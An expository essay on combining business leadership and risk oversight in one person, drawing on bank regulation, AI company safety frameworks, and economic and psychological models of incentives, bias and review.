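# Dual-Hatting of Risk Oversight Roles by Founders and Business Executives

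## What does it mean to drive a business and oversee its risk at once?

Dual-hatting means that one person holds two posts. In risk management, it refers more narrowly to a combined role in which one person answers for a business's results and also oversees the risk that business creates. At a bank, the chief financial officer (CFO), who has to meet the earnings target, may also be the chief risk officer (CRO), who has to speak up when the bank takes on too much risk in pursuit of that target. At an AI company, a co-founder may run research and also enforce the company's safety policy.

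Holding two jobs becomes a problem when one exists to check the other. Many people hold two jobs without this problem, such as a CFO who also manages the office buildings. It therefore helps to know which jobs in a large organisation exist to check which others.

### The three lines

Most large companies divide this work using the "three lines of defence", now often called the three lines model. At a bank that lends to house builders, for example, the first line is the lending team, which finds the builders, agrees the terms, brings in the interest, and is also responsible for managing the risk of its own loans. The second line is a separate group that caps the bank's total lending to house builders, monitors the total, and objects when a loan looks bad. The third line is internal audit, which later checks whether the lenders and the risk group did what they were supposed to do, and reports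 to the board of directors.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets out much the same scheme for the world's bank supervisors in *Corporate governance* (2026). It puts two functions in the second line, risk management and compliance (which monitors whether the bank obeys the law and its own rules), and says both should be independent of the business units.

The origin of the three lines of defense model is unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the first explicit mentions to about 2003 and the model's popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which regulators began to recommend it. He cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries in which 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model, though the survey excluded anyone who had not heard of it.

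The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose version of the three lines model is the one most practitioners know, treats the lines as roles and warns against picturing them as separate departments. First and second line roles "may be blended or separated", and one person can hold both. The IIA adds that people in the second line are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and objections are part of how management makes decisions. In the IIA's model, only internal audit is independent of management. A combined role that would trouble a bank supervisor can therefore fit the general model. Readers can infer little about whether a company has such a role from its claim to follow the three lines.

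Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk, only some evidence that internal audit is useful. He also cites earlier critics' complaints that second-line staff are often too close to the profit-seekers and often lack the skill to challenge them. Separating the roles should reduce the closeness but could easily worsen the lack of skill. The model is useful for describing who checks whom, but it is weak evidence that separating the checkers makes a firm safer.

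### What a chief risk officer does

The CRO runs the second line, or at least the risk management part of it. Most of the job follows from risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk a firm has decided in advance to accept in pursuit of its plans. The board sets the appetite with the CRO's help. The CRO then turns it into limits that a trader or a lending manager can use, such as caps on lending to one borrower or industry, or on losses if interest rates jump. The CRO's staff watch the positions, warn when one nears its limit, and challenge decisions that create serious risk.

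The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) to be able to meet the board or its risk committee without other executives present, and the bank to disclose publicly if it removes its CRO. These arrangements exist because a CRO's usefulness depends on telling powerful colleagues things they don't want to hear. The Committee also says that, in principle, a chief financial officer or other senior manager should not double as CRO, though it makes some allowance for small banks.

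### Three tests

A person is dual-hatted if they are responsible for revenue, a product or research output and also judge or approve the risk of that output. The problem is worse if no one else has the standing to object.

Being responsible for output involves more than selling. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, defines a "front line unit" in its guidelines for large banks as one that is accountable for a risk and that also either tries to generate revenue or reduce expenses, or provides operational or technology services to units that do (OCC, 2023). A manager whose target is to cut costs therefore belongs to the front line as much as one who sells mortgages. That seems right, because a manager can meet a cost target by skipping checks, just as a lender can meet a revenue target by making risky loans.

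An executive with two roles is judging her own work only if the risks she oversees are the same ones her business takes. A head of mortgage lending who sits on the committee that sets limits for currency trading is not doing so. Approving counts as judging, and it can compromise even a CRO who is separate from the business. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that a CRO who has approved a loan as a member of the loan committee is in an awkward position if he later needs to criticise it. Some banks give the CRO only a veto, which lets him stop a loan without ever having to favour one.

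If the answers on output and judging are both yes, the role is combined. The question about objecting determines how much independent challenge remains, and "standing" needs defining here. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, US bank regulators tie "effective challenge" to expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. The guidance is non-binding and concerns the statistical models that banks use, but the conditions are useful elsewhere. A junior analyst who spots a mistake, works for the person who made it and cannot get a hearing from the board has the expertise but lacks the independence and standing.

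### A finance chief rules on her own bonds

A hypothetical mid-sized bank has $20 billion of assets and $1.6 billion of equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Earnings are thin this year, and the CFO proposes to put $2 billion of deposits into ten-year government bonds that pay 4.5%. The bank pays depositors 2.5%, so it would earn two percentage points on the $2 billion, or $40 million a year. That would bring her much closer to her earnings target.

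The danger is a rise in interest rates. If new bonds start to pay 6.5%, nobody will pay full price for a bond that pays 4.5%. Its ten coupons and final repayment, discounted at 6.5%, are worth about $85.60 for every $100 the bank spent, which is a loss of roughly $290 million on $2 billion. The bank could keep the bonds for the whole ten years and get its $2 billion back, but in the meantime its depositors will want more than 2.5%, and if the bank has to pay them 4.5%, it will no longer earn the extra income.

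The board has therefore limited the loss from a two-point rise in rates to 15% of the bank's equity, or $240 million. The bank's existing holdings would lose $100 million in such a rise. With the new bonds, the loss would be $390 million, or about 24% of equity.

If the bank has a separate CRO, the CRO's staff run the calculation and get 24%. The CFO can then shrink the purchase to a little under $1 billion to stay within the limit, choose shorter bonds, buy a hedge that gains when rates rise, or ask to exceed the limit temporarily. If the bank exceeds the limit, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects the risk function to report a material exception to the board and keep monitoring the position. The OCC, whose guidelines for large banks cover interest rate risk, expects risk managers to tell the chief executive and the board about significant disagreements with the front line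 over a risk.

If the CFO is also the CRO, she might still turn down her own request, as people sometimes do. But she could instead change the bank's assumption about its depositors, which affects the loss figure, and she need not be dishonest to do so. Cheap deposits that stay put are worth more to a bank when rates rise, so they offset part of the loss on the bonds. If the bank's model assumes that $10 billion of stable deposits will stay at 2.5% for two years, extending that to three saves the bank two percentage points on $10 billion for one more year, worth around $170 million in today's money. The estimated loss drops from $390 million to about $220 million, which is under the limit, and she can buy every bond she wanted.

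Three years may well be the better guess, and informed people differ on such questions, but the person choosing has a target that depends on the answer. The duty to report disagreements between finance and risk doesn't help here, because the same woman runs both. Her staff may notice, but they work for her. Internal audit may notice some months later, but in the meantime the board sees a figure below the limit.

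The CFO is responsible for the bond portfolio's income and also rules on its risk, and the only people with the standing to object depend on what she tells them. This conflict comes more from her investment decisions and earnings target than from her title. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes the finance function as the part of the bank that makes sure the board and managers get accurate profit figures. A CFO who did only that, while someone else ran the bond portfolio, would have a much milder conflict.

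### The same roles at an AI company

AI companies have no interest-rate limit, but many of the leading ones have a frontier safety framework, which serves a similar purpose. This is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) name Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the most prominent, and note that thirteen more developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own.

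Campos and colleagues think that thresholds of this kind should come in pairs, so that when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company's protections must reach a certain level too. In their hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer would need a specified grade of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They found companies' published frameworks much looser, and their main complaint was that none set a clear level of tolerable risk. Even with paired thresholds, somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the line and whether the protections are good enough. (Anthropic has a named post for seeing its policy carried out, the Responsible Scaling Officer.) Like the ruling on the bonds, that decision rests on assumptions that a hopeful person could stretch.

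Schuett was the first to work out the three lines of defense for AI companies in any detail. His first line is research and product development. Responsibility for risk starts with the person who leads an individual project or product and rises to the executive in charge of the whole area, typically the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting this responsibility between several executives, because that dilutes it. His second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance team. His third is internal audit. He did not think AI labs in 2022 looked much like this. Based on public information, he thought medium-sized labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had no dedicated risk team and no internal audit. He did not want companies to fill the gap with their technical safety or policy teams, who in his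 view rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

In this scheme, research counts as output even when the company has nothing to sell yet. Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, can be dangerous while its makers are still building it. So in Schuett's mapping, a co-founder who directs research and enforces the safety policy is both at the top of the first line and in the second line.

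Campos and colleagues address that arrangement more directly. They argue that each risk should have a "risk owner" responsible for managing it, and that this should be a senior manager, since senior managers make the decisions. The executive who runs the risk process, often called the CRO, should not be a risk owner. That executive advises and challenges the risk owners and is accountable for whether the process works. Without that role, they argue, senior managers will tend to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety.

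If the risk executive only advises, however, management can ignore her advice and release the model. If she has the final say on release, she is making a risk decision, which Campos and colleagues want her to avoid. A veto like the one some banks give their CROs may be the best compromise, since it lets her block a release without giving her a reason to want one. Neither paper tests its advice inside an AI company. Schuett acknowledges that his argument is theoretical, and Campos and colleagues rely mostly on practices in other industries.

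### Borderline cases

A chief executive is responsible for both profits and the risk function, so calling every chief executive dual-hatted would make the term useless. It is more sensible to count her only when she makes the risk rulings herself or when the CRO can reach the board only through her. The OCC describes the alternative, in which risk managers take significant disagreements with the chief executive to the board or its risk committee. The IIA notes that in some countries the chief executive may also chair the board, in which case the CRO's objection to her decision comes back to her as chair.

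A person who heads both risk and compliance is not dual-hatted in this sense, because both jobs belong to the second line and neither has a sales target. The case is less clear when, in a variant Schuett raises, the compliance team is itself responsible for making the company comply and has the power to decide how. He puts such a team in the first line. If its head also assesses the result as chief risk officer, she is reviewing her own work. That is a real weakness, but it differs from that of a business executive who oversees risk, because she has no revenue or research output to protect.

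A business executive who moves into risk and gives up his old post holds only one role. He oversees whatever the business does from then on as an ordinary risk officer, and perhaps a better one for knowing how people in the business think. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sees merit in rotating staff between business and risk for that reason, but says risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. If a treasurer who bought ten-year bonds becomes CRO the following spring, he should leave the decision on selling them to someone else. The problem fades as his old decisions run off the books, but more slowly if part of his pay still depends on how his former unit does, in which case he is arguably still partly dual-hatted.

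The hardest case is a founder with a large shareholding and no product duties who oversees safety from a seat on the board. She has no output to deliver and made none of the decisions she reviews, so she does not count as dual-hatted, but she is not independent either. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's definition of an independent director rules out undue influence, including influence that comes from ownership. A founder whose fortune rises with each successful launch may want a launch more than any salaried manager with a bonus does. The narrower use of the term is preferable, though one could reasonably extend it to include her, because the remedies differ. Taking away one of the jobs fixes a combined role, and she has only one. Her conflict lies in what she owns, and if her shares also let her replace directors who might disagree with her, nobody else at the company has much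 standing to object.

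## What is lost when the overseer also drives the business?

A firm loses three separate safeguards when it combines the roles. The overseer has a reason to want the project approved, she judges her own work, and nobody else with the power to object reviews it. All three losses occurred with the finance chief who bought the bonds, but each can occur alone. A risk officer who had no part in a project may still earn a bonus from it, and an executive on a flat salary may still think too well of her own plan. Even an honest person with nothing at stake overlooks flaws that a colleague would have caught.

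### Who pays for the accident

Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a product that would earn it $100 million. If the product causes an accident, it would do $1 billion in damage. The company would bear $300 million of that through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and people outside the company would bear the other $700 million.

If the probability of an accident is p, the launch is worth 100 − 1,000p to society, including the company, and 100 − 300p to the company alone. Society should therefore accept the launch only if p is below 10%, but the company gains if p is below about 33%. At 20%, the company's expected gain is 40 and society's expected loss is 100. An executive who both runs the product and rules on its safety can approve that launch in good faith if she thinks her job is to serve the company.

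Now suppose the board gives the launch decision to a separate officer and pays her in shares. If she owns 1% of the company, the launch brings her 1 and an accident costs her 3, so she also gains from any launch with a risk below 33%. The product still launches, and lowering her threshold would take another change. The board could pay her a flat salary and tell her to apply a limit of 10%, or the law could make the company pay for more of the damage. If the company had to pay for all 1,000, its threshold would be 10%, and it would matter much less who held which post.

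Some pay packages create worse incentives than shares do. A manager who collects a bonus at launch and loses nothing after an accident gains from any launch, however dangerous. A founder with most of her wealth in the company has better incentives because she would bear her share of the 300, but the 700 would still fall on other people.

Competition raises the threshold further. If the company would also lose 50 by holding back, because a competitor would take its customers, it would gain from launching at any risk below 50%. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other for trades, where managing risk costs more when time is short. Each firm that drops its risk management adds to the time pressure on the others, so all of them may drop it, which makes sense for each firm but harms them as a group. A firm that gave risk oversight to a separate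 executive would still face this pressure.

### The task with a number attached

Most oversight depends on how someone spends the week, rather than on a single decision like a launch. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer cannot see effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a commission on a result that depends partly on luck. The more luck affects the result, the more the employer has to pay a cautious worker to accept the risk, so commissions suit tasks whose results clearly reflect effort.

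Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can tell whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. They assume that the builder will work a certain number of hours without any bonus and does not mind how he divides them. If the owner offers even a small bonus for speed, the builder earns most by putting all his hours into speed, so he neglects detail. The owner therefore does best to pay a flat fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

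In that example, each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other. The general result also covers cases where it takes less. When the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, the best commission on the first equals the value of an extra hour spent on it, minus the value of the other work that hour displaces. Say an extra hour of selling is worth 10 to a bank, an extra hour of checking risks is worth 8, and each hour of selling takes half an hour from checking. The best commission is 10 − 4 = 6. If each hour of selling took a full hour from checking worth 12, the bank would do better to offer no commission.

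The quality of risk oversight is hard to measure. Suppose careful oversight cuts a bank's yearly chance of disaster from 4% to 1%. The bank would then avoid disaster in 96 years out of 100 under a careless overseer and in 99 under a careful one, so a board could hardly tell them apart from one year's results. Earnings, by contrast, are reported every quarter. A finance chief who also runs risk and earns a bonus on profit will tend to give risk only the time left over.

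The employer can respond by weakening the bonus or by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give one all the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. A bank that followed this would give its finance chief a large bonus and its risk chief mostly salary. If one person holds both jobs, the bank must either weaken the reward for earnings and lose some effort on the business, or keep the reward strong and lose some care in oversight.

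Holmstrom and Milgrom list several reasons to be careful with this result. Employers cannot always separate quality from output, as when an engineer settles dozens of safety questions while designing a product. The two-worker model also assumes that tasks only compete for a person's time. The case for splitting tasks weakens if doing one makes the other easier, as running research may make it easier to see what is dangerous about a model. This possible benefit is part of the argument for giving oversight to a founder.

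Another of their results is that no task should ever be the responsibility of two people, which resembles Schuett's advice against dividing responsibility for a risk between several executives. This result does not show whether a second reviewer is worth having, because the model leaves out mistakes that one person makes and another catches. The second worker in the model only adds more hours of the same labour, and making both responsible exposes two people to the same luck.

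### When a separate risk manager fails

In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) asked when an independent risk manager is useful. In their model, a trader picks one of two assets and a risk manager approves or rejects her choice. Each asset pays off in one of two equally likely situations and loses money in the other. Their average payoffs are the same, but one has bigger wins and losses. Before choosing, the trader sees a signal that points to the right asset more often than not. She shares in the gains but not the losses, so she is tempted to pick the riskier asset even when the signal points to the safer one.

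The risk manager also gains a little when an asset he approved succeeds. But approval uses capital that he could give to other traders, and he learns how scarce that capital is only after the trader has chosen an asset. He is therefore more likely to approve an asset he expects to succeed, and the trader takes this into account.

In a worked example, the effect of adding a risk manager depends on how he is paid. Suppose the trader's signal is right 70% of the time, and the chance of approval is proportional to what the risk manager expects to gain. Without a risk manager, the trader follows a signal for the safer asset only if a win on the risky one would pay her less than about 2.3 times as much (0.7 divided by 0.3). A risk manager who gains the same from either asset raises this limit to about 5.4, because the signal affects both her odds of winning and her odds of approval, so the ratio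 is squared. If his reward instead grows with the risky asset's upside in the same proportion as hers, the limit falls back to 2.3. Suppose a risky win would pay her four times as much and the signal favors the safer asset. She would correctly choose the safer asset under the first risk manager but wrongly choose the risky one under the second, as she would if she approved her own trades.

The example of the officer with 1% of the shares shows the same thing. In the model, even a risk manager with the right pay can fail, because a trader whose risky win pays six times as much will still propose the wrong asset. This can happen when her bonus becomes steeper or the assets become riskier. Landier and colleagues note that greater optimism about the risky project has the same effect, which is relevant to founders because they tend to believe in their products more than anyone else does.

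Favours can also undo a risk manager's independence. Suppose a win pays the trader 1 on the safer asset and 4 on the risky one, and pays the risk manager 0.5 on either. If she proposes the risky asset against the signal, he approves it 15% of the time. If she also promises him something worth about 0.5 for approving, he approves it more than two-thirds of the time. Her expected gain then rises from 0.18 to 0.46, compared with 0.25 if she proposes the right asset. Landier and colleagues give a lucrative career on the trading side as an example of such a promise. A chief risk officer who hopes to run a business division one day is open to the same inducement, even if nobody mentions it.

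As a partial remedy, Landier and colleagues suggest charging more for capital when a proposal goes against the evidence. In their model, a high enough charge always works, but the firm needs good information to set it, and market prices can make a dangerous asset look cheap to hold. They support all this with reasoning and some remarks from banks about their losses in 2007 and 2008, but they did not test it on data.

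### Two advocates or one judge

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer two people with opposite stakes to an overseer with no stake. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains this reasoning and extends it. A decision maker can move in one direction, move in the other or keep the status quo. She needs evidence on both sides and hires people to find it. A contract can refer to her decision more easily than to the quality of the evidence, so she rewards them according to what she decides.

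Suppose one investigator can search for evidence on each side of a decision. Each search costs her 10 and finds evidence 30% of the time, and she earns a reward whenever the decision leaves the status quo. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and she earns nothing. One search gives her a 30% chance of the reward, and both give her 42%, the chance that exactly one succeeds. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the reward must be about 83 to make it worth her while, and her expected pay is 35 for work that costs her 20. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second would lower her chance of a reward, and no reward of this kind would make her do it.

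With two advocates, each earns a reward only if the decision goes her way. This happens 21% of the time, when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, so a reward of about 48 covers her cost of 10 on average. The decision maker therefore pays about 20 on average for both searches. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the result, finding that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial experts even when pay can depend on the information itself.

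An executive in a combined role has less reason than the lone investigator to look at both sides, because she gains only when the decision is to launch. She argues for launching, and nobody has a reason to look for evidence against it. The theory also implies that a board may learn more from a risk officer who tries to stop launches than from a neutral one, provided that someone else argues for launching.

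Beniers and colleagues added time to the model. When both advocates search over two periods and one finds something early, the other may lose motivation because the decision is already moving away from her. The decision maker then has to overpay to keep her searching. It is cheaper to have the first advocate report before the second starts, and to base the second's reward on what the first found. If the first has made a good case, the second earns her reward by bringing the decision back to the status quo. European budgets roughly follow this order, with spending ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. So does a business proposal followed by a risk review. Working in sequence either takes longer or means that each side searches less.

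A key assumption is that nobody can forge or hide evidence. The bank's finance chief could do something close to that by choosing the assumption about depositors on which the board's figure depended. For cases where people can hide evidence, Beniers and colleagues cite earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a decision maker who takes reports at face value is more likely to learn what she needs when several interested parties have conflicting aims. An opponent is therefore more valuable where a combined role is most worrying.

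### Believing one's own case

These models assume that the executive sees the risk clearly and then follows her interest, but psychologists doubt that people keep judgment and interest so separate. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of Interest* (2004) proposes that this happens because self-interest works quickly and automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. People then have trouble correcting for an influence they did not notice.

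The most relevant experiments ask people to argue for one side and then judge impartially. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) began with 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own views of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

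Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had reasons to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. They also had no real client to please.

For the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, many of them probably students, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their side publicly. Then they gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. Sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

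The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these amounts account for only a small part of the gap of nearly $8 million.

Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their side's gain, and some the prospect of future business from their client. Agents leaned towards their side under all three arrangements, with no significant difference between them. This suggests that level pay, which made the risk manager useful in the trading model, may not be enough. An officer on a flat salary who spends her days helping a product team may come to see the product as they do. But each pay group had only about 19 agents, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the sums were only a few dollars.

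A third experiment kept the agents' fee flat and varied how well they knew their clients. The bias persisted, and it was not significantly weaker among agents who never met the client. The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations, again with a reward for accuracy. Buyers gave a figure of $11.0 million and sellers $18.4 million. Of the participants, buyers and sellers are the closest match to an executive in a combined role, because their own earnings depended on the price.

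Studies of legal disputes have found similar results. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock and colleagues found that negotiators who knew which side of a lawsuit they were on reached deadlock more often. They argued that the role had biased how people read the facts. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, cite earlier research showing overconfidence and self-serving views of fairness among lawyers and law students who represent a client.

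Another result, from a "corruption game" that Di Tella and colleagues published in 2015, has held up less well. Players who could take more from a partner were more likely to believe that the partner had behaved unfairly. A close replication, large enough to detect an effect of the original size, found no such bias. The evidence is therefore stronger that people adopt the outlook of a side they represent than that they invent convenient beliefs about others whenever they stand to gain. The stronger evidence is also more relevant here, because a combined role involves representing a side. Still, none of these experiments compared an executive who reviewed her own project with a separate reviewer inside a firm.

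A distorted risk estimate does harm even when the executive's incentives are perfect. In the launch example, where the chance of an accident is 20%, an executive who sincerely applies society's limit of 10% will still approve the launch if she has convinced herself that the chance is 9%. Changing her pay would not help, because she already wants to apply the right limit.

Disclosing the conflict may not help much either. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure can increase bias, partly because advisers then feel licensed to give slanted advice, according to their abstract on Decision Science News. Conflicts of interest may also bias the rules themselves. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, Loewenstein and his colleagues found motivated bias in how doctors and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest policies. A founder could bring the same bias to a safety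 policy that she drafts and will later enforce.

### The second pair of eyes

Even without bias or bad incentives, combining the roles leaves one reviewer where there could be two. If a competent reviewer misses 20% of the flaws in a product, and a second, equally good reviewer makes mistakes independently of the first, both would miss only 4% of the flaws (0.2 × 0.2).

Reviewers are rarely that independent. They may have the same training, rely on the same test results or answer to the same boss, and the second may read the first one's conclusion before starting. If each misses a share m of flaws and the correlation between their errors is r, together they miss m² + r × m(1 − m). When m is 20% and r is 0.5, they miss 12%. If one person holds both posts, r is 1 and the share missed stays at 20%. She may catch a slip on a second reading, but if she misunderstood something the first time, she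 will probably misunderstand it again.

| Who reviews | Flaws missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 |
| Two equally good reviewers with independent errors | 4 |
| Two equally good reviewers, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12 |
| A good reviewer and a weaker one who misses 40%, independent errors | 8 |
| One person in two posts | 20 |

Some complain that second-line staff lack the skill to challenge the business. Lack of skill does hurt, but the table shows that a second reviewer who misses twice as many flaws as the first can add more than an equally skilled one who thinks like the first. This gain disappears if each reviewer relies on the other to catch flaws. If both become careless enough to miss 45% of flaws, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer.

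A second reviewer also raises false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound products and either can block a launch, two independent reviewers block 19% of sound products. Suppose a company has 100 products, each worth 100 to it, and 20 have a flaw that is certain to cause the accident described earlier. On average, a single reviewer lets four flawed products through and blocks eight sound ones, while two reviewers let 0.8 through and block about 15. Counting lost sales and accidents, the second reviewer cuts society's losses from 4,400 to 2,240 but raises the company's own losses from 1,600 to 1,680. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore decide, by a small margin, to do without the second reviewer.

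## What is gained by giving oversight to a founder or top executive?

In the example with two reviewers, either one could block a product. Many risk officers have no such power. They can warn the head of a business, who can thank them and carry on. The case for giving oversight to a founder or another top executive starts from that weakness and rests on five claims:

1. Oversight reduces risk only when the overseer's objections prevail, meaning that the company changes its plans because of them.
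2. A founder's objections prevail more often than a hired officer's.
3. A founder understands the technology better and hears of problems sooner.
4. A founder can put staff and computing power into fixing a problem without asking anyone.
5. Colleagues may simply ignore a separate officer.

If all five hold, a founder may stop more dangers than a separate officer would, even if her stake in the business makes her overlook some. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive or head of research who didn't found the company, though they usually have less influence.

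Objections can do some good even when they are overruled. In the trading model, the trader sometimes changed a proposal because it might be refused. An objection that a manager overrules may also reach the board, which can act on it later. But an overseer whose objections never change anything will soon stop deterring anyone, so the first claim is close to right.

### Spotting a danger and stopping it

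Suppose 100 dangers arise in a company's products over several years. An officer from outside spots 80 of them because he has no stake in the products, but he prevails only 40% of the time, so he stops 32. A founder spots only 60 because she believes in the products, but she prevails 90% of the time, so she stops 54.

The founder keeps her lead until the number of dangers she spots falls to about 36, since 90% of 36 is roughly 32, the officer's total. More generally, the break-even point depends on the ratio of the two success rates, here 40 to 90, so the founder does better as long as she spots more than about 44% as many dangers as the officer. The officer could also catch up by prevailing 67.5% of the time instead of 40%.

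These figures are only illustrations, and the 90% applies only once the founder objects. Her authority helps her prevail over other people, but when she wants the launch herself, she may not object at all. Suppose half the dangers arise in projects she is pushing herself, and she acts on only one in five of those she notices there. She still stops 54% of the dangers in other people's projects, but only about 11% of those in her own. The average is about 32%, the same as the officer's.

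The dangers she misses may be the worst ones. Suppose ten of the 100 dangers account for half the harm, and all ten come from a design she is proud of. If she overlooks those ten but spots 60 others and stops 54 of them, she prevents only 30% of the harm. The officer, who has no such blind spot, prevents 32%.

The comparison also leaves out the founder's contribution after a company appoints an officer. If she continues to stop 54 dangers and his mistakes are independent of hers, he spots 32 of the 40 that she missed and prevails on about 13 of them, so together they stop about 67. She may be less attentive once oversight is someone else's job, but the company would do worse with both of them than with her alone only if she spotted fewer than 38 dangers, down from 60.

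A company could replace these guesses with facts from its own records. It could count how many safety objections changed a plan, and how often someone had already noticed a problem that surfaced after a launch. It could also check whether the founder delays her own projects as readily as other people's. The counts can mislead, though, because an officer who raises only the objections he expects to win will have a high success rate, and one whom engineers consult early may rarely need to object.

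### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior has the right to choose one. Either may or may not learn how good the projects are. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse by herself. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

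For example, suppose the superior's favourite project is worth 100 to her, the subordinate's favourite is worth 50 to her on average, and the subordinate is informed 90% of the time. If she is informed 20% of the time, she makes 20% of the decisions, he in effect makes 72%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act. Her expected gain is 20 + 36 = 56, before the cost of her effort. If she were informed 70% of the time and he worked just as hard, that gain would be 83.5.

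Suppose the superior is a chief risk officer who can veto launches, and the subordinate is a head of research. The officer formally has the final say, but one who can't follow the research will approve most proposals. A founder who built the technology knows enough to use the veto. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should keep the right to decide on matters she already knows very well, such as a company's core competencies. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for giving oversight to a founder.

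This benefit shrinks when the executive is overloaded. In the model, a superior who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each one and ends up approving bad projects. A founder who runs research and also oversees its safety risks the same problem. She may understand how an AI model works without knowing what the latest tests found, and if she hasn't read the results, real authority passes to whoever summarised them for her.

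Close involvement can also discourage investigation. The more often a superior steps in, the less a subordinate gains from investigating, because the superior may decide without him. A safety researcher who expects the founder to decide independently may therefore dig less deeply. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. A founder's close involvement should therefore help more in enforcing a clear limit than in directing a search for unknown dangers.

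In the model, a decision's value also depends mainly on what the superior wants. If a founder's wishes differ from the public's, her real authority lets her push a dangerous project through as easily as it lets her stop one. If the board is the superior and the founder the subordinate, the theory implies that the board will mostly approve what she proposes. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who don't get involved until the company's annual report, which they then usually have to approve.

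### Who hears the bad news

Overseers can only object to problems they know about. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a chief executive who knows things about the company that the board doesn't. If he shares them, he gets better advice, but the board also becomes better able to overrule him. Independent directors interfere more, so beyond a certain degree of independence he stops telling them things. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, which monitors less but learns more from the chief executive.

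A risk officer could face the same problem. If research teams see him mainly as someone who stops projects, they may leave awkward results out of their reports. An outside officer who would have spotted 80 dangers might then spot only 40 and stop 16.

It is less clear that a founder would hear more. She may be friendly, but she also decides which projects continue, and Aghion and Tirole show why subordinates may withhold information from such a superior. Suppose an engineer's favourite project is worth 10 to him, and the founder's favourite is worth 3 to him. If she doesn't know enough to choose, he has a 60% chance of being able to propose his own, which is worth 6 to him on average. If she does, she chooses hers and he gets 3, so he is better off not helping her learn. He would help if their aims were close enough. A founder whose engineers share her goals may therefore hear of problems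 early, although people who share a goal also tend to miss the same problems.

Adams and Ferreira find that the chief executive's reluctance to share information disappears if different people advise and monitor him, as in countries where companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board. Similarly, a company's engineers could consult one person about risk while another held the power to block their work. This would divide oversight further rather than combine it with an executive role.

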